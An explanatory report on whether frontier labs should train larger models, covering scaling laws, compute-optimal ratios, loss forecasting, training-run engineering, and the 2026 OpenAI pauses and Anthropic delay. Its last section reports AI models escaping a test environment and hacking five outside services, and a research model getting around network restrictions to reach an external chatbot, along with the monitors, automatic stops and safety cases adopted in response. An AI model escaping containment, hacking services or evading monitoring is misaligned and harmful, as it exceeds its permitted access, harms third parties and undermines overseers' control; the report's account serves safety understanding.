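# Whether frontier AI labs should keep training larger models: scaling, pauses and the evidence

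## What scaling is and what labs have to decide

Scaling an AI model means training it with more computation, on more data, or with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than earlier models. Leading AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have bet very large sums that bigger training runs produce more capable models. After each model, a lab has to decide whether to start a larger run, wait, or use its chips for something else.

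The lab can instead use its computing power to give an existing model more of the later stages of training, test new methods on small models, or serve paying customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. By comparison, it puts the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run at a few hundred million dollars. The lab can also wait, as OpenAI did for short periods in 2026.

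Arguments about whether to train larger models often treat two questions as one. The first is the factual question of whether scaling works, meaning whether a larger training run yields a more capable model and whether enough scaling could produce general intelligence, roughly the ability to match capable people across nearly all intellectual work. The second is whether labs should proceed. A yes to the first does not settle the second. Some people who expect scaling to keep working want the next run as soon as possible, while others want nobody to start it because they expect it to succeed. Someone who thinks scaling has stopped working may oppose the same run as a waste of electricity.

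Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, both believe that scaling works and are discussing when to limit it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats progress in the basic stage of training as the key to where AI is going, and proposes that labs use their measurements of that progress to set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In his summary of the idea, each lab would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

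### How labs train and measure a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, produces a base model. During this stage, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the tokens that came next.

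A base model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so labs add later training stages, known together as post-training. The most important is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score for the result. Kaplan describes RL as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, instead says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Once the model is in use, it requires inference compute, the computation behind each answer, and it requires much more if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before replying.

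The standard score for a base model is its loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The pretraining loss is the average over every token of a text that the model did not see in training, and lower is better. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.85 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.4, about the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. The "log-perplexity" that OpenAI publishes is the loss.

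The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies two limits of this measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). Loss covers only pretraining, so it misses at least half of what makes a current model good. It also varies with the test text and with how a lab splits text into tokens, which makes figures from different labs hard to compare.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for estimating this number that the field still uses. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. A machine doing a quadrillion operations a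 second would need more than 300 years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so labs spread the work over very large numbers of chips.

Researchers use separate tests, called benchmarks, to measure whether a model can do tasks such as repairing a program or checking a proof. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch AI's index for language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026.

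### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss from parameters, data or computation. The formulas that made the idea famous date from 2020 and 2022. Their general form has held up much better than their constants, which were fitted to the models and text of that time.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each input, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor:

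- with parameters as the only limit, L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- with data as the only limit, L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- with computation as the limit, and the best split between model size and data, L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the computation multiplies it by 0.89. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered within wide limits. Taken literally, these formulas imply that the loss would keep falling toward zero, which no predictor of human text could reach. The paper states that the curves must flatten somewhere but reports no sign of this in its own data.

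The practical advice was that a lab with ten times the computation should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. This favors model size even though the exponent for data is the larger of the two. The reason is that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach any given loss (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Labs followed the advice for two years, training ever larger models on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

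*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned the earlier finding by Kaplan's group. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement mainly to two features of the earlier work. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for shrinking the size of the adjustments however long the run, which made training on less data look worse than it was, and many of its models were very small. To test their conclusion directly, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects,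 it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Their formula has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

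Those constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Part of the difference came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from fitting software that stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team confirmed. The same fault made the reported error margins far too narrow. Margins of that width would have required about 600,000 training runs.

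On balance, the correction strengthened the Chinchilla result. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla and found the same ratio by two other methods. The new constants also imply about 20, so all three methods now agree. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but labs usually have broader goals. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer will then cost less to produce.

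### What ten times the computation buys

Suppose a lab has trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and is considering 10²⁶. Training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 120N² and N = √(C/120). The 10²⁵ FLOP model would therefore have about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens, and the 10²⁶ FLOP model would have about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

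| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.29 trillion | 0.91 trillion |
| Training tokens (D) | 5.8 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Penalty for finite parameters | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.91 | 1.88 |

Ten times the computation lowers the loss from about 1.85 to about 1.80. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 15.7% to 16.5%. With the corrected constants, the loss falls by only about 0.03. With Hoffmann's constants, a further tenfold increase, to 10²⁷ FLOP, would lower the loss by another 0.03. All of these figures are extrapolations, since the smaller of the two runs already uses 17 times Chinchilla's computation, and Hoffmann's group had only Gopher and Chinchilla to compare at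 large scale.

Each step costs ten times as much as the last and brings a smaller gain, so a lab needs to be sure that the gain is worth something in ability. Even a small difference in loss can accompany a noticeable difference in ability. The same formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a gap of about 0.06, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. This is one pair of models on one benchmark, and nobody has a formula that predicts skills from loss. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the labs, as saying of OpenAI's loss chart that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

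The regularity matters because labs can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues noted, so they cannot learn by trial and error at full scale. A dependable curve lets them use cheap runs to estimate the loss an expensive run will reach. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Few industrial projects this expensive come with such a forecast, but it covers only loss, and labs still have to judge what the product will be worth.

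### Three claims about scaling

"Scaling works" and "scaling has hit a wall" can each refer to any of three claims: that the scaling law holds, that labs are using more and more computation for training, and that each tenfold increase is worth its cost. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and each depends on different evidence.

Testing whether the scaling law holds requires the loss and training computation of a series of models built in much the same way. OpenAI's figures from November 2026 give the loss, but plot it against dates instead of computation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the company's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Better methods and data can lower loss without more computation, so this faster fall does not by itself show that the law holds.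 Raschka welcomed the chart as evidence that pretraining has not stalled, but said he would still love to see it with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Labs choose how much computation to use in training, and the scaling law could hold even if they chose not to increase it. Epoch AI found in September 2025 that the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, yet most of the leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the computation of GPT-4. The biggest models were often not the best ones. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If he is right, the larger run in the table above used more computation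 than most of the models Anthropic released this year. The counting is open to dispute, because when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's computation belongs in the smaller one's total.

The value of a tenfold increase in computation depends on what else that computation could be used for, and GPT-4.5 is the standard example. OpenAI released this much larger successor to GPT-4 in February 2025. Epoch AI gives it 138 on its index, about 11 points above the original GPT-4 and the highest score of any model up to then that did not reason at length before answering. But o1, an OpenAI model that did reason at length, had scored 143 two months earlier. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported at the launch that the new model already lagged its competitors. These results are consistent with the scaling law, because the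 larger run did produce a better base model, even though training a model to reason at length had produced a better product more cheaply.

According to Epoch AI, most labs used about a hundred times as much computation on pretraining as on everything after it (post-training) until reasoning models arrived in September 2024. New reinforcement learning methods then made tripling post-training computation at least as useful as tripling pretraining computation. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Anthropic was ahead of it in coding, and it didn't have time for the extra experiments and training data this would have required. It applied them to a smaller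 model instead. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, very likely with less training computation than GPT-4.5, and scored 150.

It is hard to tell from the index alone how far that result generalizes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months, just as progress sped up. Post-training also could not keep growing so quickly. Tripling it was cheap because it was a small part of the total training cost, and Epoch AI expected its growth to slow within little more than a year, as it caught up with the rest. Its best guess was that OpenAI would then return to larger runs, and that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

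## How a lab prepares a large training run

Before training a larger model, a lab trains small ones, which need thousands of times less computation, and uses them to settle as many questions as it can. OpenAI's team worked on GPT-4.5 for about a year before training began, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes on a video in which the team described the project.

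### Forecasting the loss

The small models share the large one's design and data but differ in size and length of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used such models to plan a family of open-weight models. Meta set several budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each one. At each budget, a model of intermediate size reached the lowest loss. Smaller models were too small for the budget, and larger ones could be trained on only a little text. Meta drew a line through the best sizes and extended it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest of the small budgets. The line gave a best size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta then built a model with 405 billion parameters. The predicted ratio was twice the one Hoffmann's group had found, so a lab can't safely copy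 the ratio from an older paper that used other data.

A lab can use the same kind of series to predict the final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is a lower limit on the loss, like E in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and reports that the forecast closely matched the final loss.

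A forecast over that distance depends heavily on c, the floor on the loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published fits and reports that nearly all the studies that leave out c find that loss falls with an exponent of about 0.05. With the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.154. Suppose a small run ends at a loss of 2.5 and the lab wants to forecast a run with 10,000 times the computation. The forecast is 1.58 with no floor and 1.89 with a floor of 1.69. The difference of 0.31 is about six times the reduction in loss from going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

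The choice of test text also matters. In the GPT-4.5 video, which Glenn Lockwood quotes in his notes, *GPT 4.5*, a member of the team explains that if the test text resembles the training text, a change that makes the model memorize better will look like a gain in intelligence. Private code avoids most of that problem because it isn't on the internet. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own internal code, and it used the same kind of text for the 2026 chart that Cotra and Denain analyzed.

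The GPT-4 forecast is good evidence that the method can work, but OpenAI gave no figure for the error and published the forecast only after it had succeeded. Labs have had little reason to publish forecasts that turned out wrong.

### Choosing the model's size and settings

A lab that splits its computation badly between parameters and tokens wastes much of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that, for a model the size of GPT-2, switching from the Kaplan group's advice to the Hoffmann group's was equivalent to having 1.75 times the computation. For a model the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the estimate is four times.

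If a lab expects heavy use, it can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Under the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with half the parameters of the 10²⁵ FLOP model in the table above could reach the same loss if trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens instead of 5.8 trillion. Training would take 34% more computation, but each token the model then read or wrote would take half as much. The smaller model becomes cheaper overall once customers have used about 12 trillion tokens. Meta went much further with its smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

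The cost of running the finished model also affects its design. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Its developers considered doubling the number of attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones. In their small-scale tests, this lowered the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. But it would also raise the computation needed to process a very long document by 83%, so they kept the smaller number.

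The lab then has to set the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes computation. The best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out how to rescale a network's starting values and learning rates with its width so that the best settings stay roughly the same as the network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much computation as the large model's pretraining.

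DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has used a more empirical method. In *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), its researchers found the best settings for several small amounts of computation and fitted a trend to them. Under the resulting formulas, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the learning rate by about a quarter and roughly doubles the batch, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments.

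### Choosing the training data

A lab can't afford to train a full-sized model on every candidate mixture of web pages, code and books. Instead, it usually trains a small model on each mixture and compares the models' benchmark scores. But very small models often do no better than chance, in which case their scores don't show which mixture is better.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) get more information out of small models by giving them an expert's worked solution and checking how well they predict each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to some of the right steps. The measure that worked best for choosing data counts how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions, with more weight on common tokens.

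They tested this on 25 bodies of training text. Other researchers had already trained a model with 1 billion parameters on each, so the true ranking was known. Using models with as few as 4 million parameters, and about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's computation, the new measure ordered more than 85% of the pairs of texts correctly. Ranking the texts by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to match that accuracy.

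The saving is large, but a 1-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and the benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues haven't shown that the method picks the best data for hard reasoning.

### Forecasting abilities

Before committing to a large run, a lab wants to know what the model will be able to do, but task scores are much harder to forecast than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced one cause of this difficulty across five model families and a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks.

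The probability a model gives to the text of the right answer rises fairly steadily with computation. A multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong answers, because the model's answer is whichever listed option has the highest probability, and all other continuations are ignored. Suppose a small model gives 4% to the right answer and 3% to the most tempting wrong one, while a larger model gives them 8% and 10%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is lower (2.53, compared with 3.22).

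On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer had a rank correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted only the probability on the listed options, the share fell to 40%, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. To forecast the score, a lab would also have to forecast how probability moves among the wrong answers. This explanation doesn't directly apply to tasks without listed options, such as writing a program.

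OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Most of the other forecasts were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

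Forecasting a large model's performance from small models works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because a success rate of zero gives no trend to extend. Nobody can yet use this method on some of the problems a lab would most like to know about. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only after pretraining loss drops below a certain level. If every small model's loss is above that level, a lab can't predict the improvement from their scores.

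The worked-solution method might help here, since it gives a signal even for models that always fail. Patel and colleagues also used it to rank 18 finished reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks. They combined 80 measures of agreement with the expert and tested the combination on benchmarks they had not used to fit it. Its rank correlation with the real scores averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Loss was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the models came from six families and got much of their skill from post-training.

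Patel's group did another experiment that is closer to what a lab needs during a run. They used results from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The typical error of the group's method was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on computation. But the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one it missed by 6.9 points while the computation-based forecast was almost exact.

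Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, argues that a few expert solutions will always be easier to get than a full testing environment. That makes forecasting from such solutions attractive for expensive tasks. But the experiment followed only one model through training. A lab deciding whether to build a model ten times larger has to extrapolate from one size to another, and nobody has shown that these measures can be used that way.

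### Running the training job

A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so engineers test the hardware and software together before they start. DeepSeek planned to train its V3 model with less precise arithmetic than usual, which saves time and memory. It first trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and checked that their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with standard arithmetic. The full run, which DeepSeek describes in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), then took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

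Hardware fails often in a large training run, and one failure can stop the whole job because all the chips work on the same model in step. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. It traced roughly 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

To limit the work lost to faults, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. If a fault occurs every three hours and the program saves once an hour, the lab loses about half an hour of work each time, or a sixth of the total. Saving every ten minutes cuts that to about 3%, not counting restart time. Meta kept its chips doing useful training more than 90% of the time.

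Training can also go wrong while the machines keep working. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, from which the model may or may not recover. In *PaLM* (2022), Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues at Google report about 20 spikes while training the PaLM model. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text, and the loss didn't spike again at that point. Bad text apparently wasn't the cause, because the same batches caused no spike when the researchers trained on them from a different checkpoint.

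Newer reports describe smoother runs. DeepSeek trained V3 without any rollbacks or a loss spike it couldn't recover from. The Kimi team saw a warning sign in a smaller model, where some of the internal scores that control attention grew far too large. The team added a step that shrinks the relevant parameters when this happens, then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. These are developers' accounts of runs that succeeded, so they probably make large-scale training look easier than it is.

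A small shift in the loss may be noise or the first sign of a bug, so deciding whether to intervene takes judgment. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team as saying that when the run looked bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. The lab can let the run continue while it investigates, roll back to a checkpoint and change something, or give up on the run.

### The GPT-4.5 project

GPT-4.5 is the best-documented large run whose results disappointed many people. OpenAI planned it around a big new cluster of chips and aimed for a tenfold increase over GPT-4. By the company's convention, a hundredfold increase raised the GPT number by 1, so a tenfold increase raised it by 0.5.

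The team did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk. No single cluster had enough chips for the final run, so engineers had to use more than one. They launched with known problems unsolved, and training was at first so slow that the estimated finishing date was about two years away. Fixes during the run brought the date much closer.

One bug caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps. The cause was a fault in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the widely used software that the training program relied on. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes, according to Deciphr AI. Fixing the function also cleared up several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

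OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 correctly answered 78% of a set of questions about people, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for the reasoning model o1. But it did worse than o1 and the smaller o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, which include hard technical tasks. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours (Fortune, 2025).

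GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to use. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. The team described loss as still predictable, and thezvi notes that GPT-4.5's loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. Lockwood, however, calls GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

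Press reports describe a more troubled project than OpenAI does. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, described a model code-named Orion, which people then expected to become GPT-5. OpenAI later said that Orion was GPT-4.5, in a post that Thompson reproduces. The Journal's unnamed sources said that Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024 and that OpenAI had done at least two large runs. Each run brought new problems and fell short of researchers' hopes, according to the passage OODA Loop republished.

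TechSpot's summary of the article adds that the first run went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a full-scale run would be very slow and expensive. That sounds like one of the trial runs the team mentions in the video, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it was, so we don't know how many full-scale runs it attempted.

Reports of trouble continued after GPT-4.5. When Google released Gemini 3, The Information reported that Google had made the model so good partly by improving pretraining, an area where OpenAI had recently struggled. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since they show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But the figures would look much the same if OpenAI had chosen to spend its effort elsewhere, as Epoch AI believes it did with GPT-5, and both explanations could be true. The published evidence doesn't show whether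 OpenAI abandoned any large runs in this period, or how many.

### When stopping is cheap

A lab loses the least by stopping while it is still training small models. If each one uses at most a ten-thousandth of the final run's computation, a hundred of them use at most 1% of it. Larger trial runs use much more, but a bad result can still save the lab from a far bigger mistake. If the lab cancels a run after the chips are in place, it can use the chips for other work.

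Pausing the main run briefly is much cheaper than abandoning it. The Journal put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars, or about $2.7 million a day. At that rate, leaving the chips idle for two weeks would cost the lab about $38 million. It would lose less if it used them for other work, and a checkpoint would let it resume the run where it left off. Labs have paused runs briefly for safety reasons as well as technical ones. A pause may also let a competitor release its model first, and the effect of that is harder to estimate.

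A lab that abandons the run halfway writes off about $250 million, though it may be able to salvage a usable model. Labs usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which reduces the loss further. If a run stops before this stage, the model is worse than one from a run planned to be that short. The Kimi team held K2's learning rate steady for the first 10 trillion tokens and lowered it over the last 5.5 trillion. With a schedule like that, a lab can stop early, lower the learning rate over a shorter final stage from the latest checkpoint, and still get a reasonable model.

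The lab also learns more as the run goes on. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 for dangerous capabilities throughout training, so it could find a problem before the model was finished. By the end of the run, the lab has spent nearly all of the training money, but it can still avoid the cost of serving the model. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it told developers that it had not decided whether to keep offering them the model long term, because it was so expensive to run.

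## When labs have paused or delayed training

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the fall. Anthropic then delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The pauses and the delay were self-imposed, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the labs' own statements.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped all jobs on its research clusters in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

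On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and the announcement mentions no halt to pretraining. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold after the two weeks ended. The company gave no start date for that run and said it first wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight.

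OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it had concluded on August 7 that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The August announcement doesn't name the person or committee that ordered the pause.

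During those weeks, OpenAI's engineers separated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from one another, removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and had testers attack the result. They also extended monitoring, which had focused on RL runs and on models that staff were already using. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

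Many Astra jobs still didn't meet the new standard on August 18, so they stayed on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

The public had only OpenAI's word that training had stopped and that the safeguards were in place. The companies that OpenAI's models had hacked could examine their own systems, but not OpenAI's training schedule. OpenAI promised a technical report on the incident and said it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed.

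### The September pause and the rules that followed

On September 20, an OpenAI research model working on an information-search task got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside the company. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report by the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff stepped in three minutes later.

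OpenAI judged the incident less serious than the earlier ones but stopped more work in response. It halted training and evaluation of its newest generation of models and all internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. The company disclosed the pause on September 25 and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1.

The model attempted this kind of escape even though the training process already penalized it. OpenAI blocked the route at two separate layers, but that did not address the model's tendency to look for one. It therefore decided to begin a new run with more alignment measures instead of restarting the old one. This meant giving up at least some of the computation already spent on the old run, though 北京商报 doesn't report how much.

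By the time OpenAI announced the restart in October, it had barred internet access during frontier training and begun a campaign to find other ways a model might escape. The day before the announcement, two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Their findings are better evidence than anything outsiders had in August, because the two organizations had examined at least some of the systems. The findings also suggest that OpenAI resumed training before finding all the important weaknesses. KSL doesn't say how serious the vulnerabilities were, or whether OpenAI had fixed them by then.

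Three days before the restart, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The August monitoring rule lets training continue unless something sets off an alarm, whereas requiring a safety case would make the lab justify continuing even if nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI calls this standard aspirational and concedes that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as in those industries.

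OpenAI published a fuller set of rules on November 18. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers, with a review between stages. OpenAI can therefore keep a research model from most employees as well as from the public.

The rules also provide for much faster stops. OpenAI can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before staff stepped in. The faster cutoff would not have shortened that delay, because the 35 seconds start only when staff give the order. An automatic stop could have shortened it, but only if the monitoring had identified the escape sooner.

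### Anthropic's delay

Axios reported that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. Three months later, Anthropic chose to delay a training run.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that they required better security and alignment than it had at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision on November 30. The security work concerns the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

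Amodei attributes the decision to "we", without naming a committee or a vote. He also gives no measurable standard by which an outsider could judge when security and alignment were good enough. The delay was still under way in early December, so six weeks was only its planned length, and it was too early to know what would change before pretraining began.

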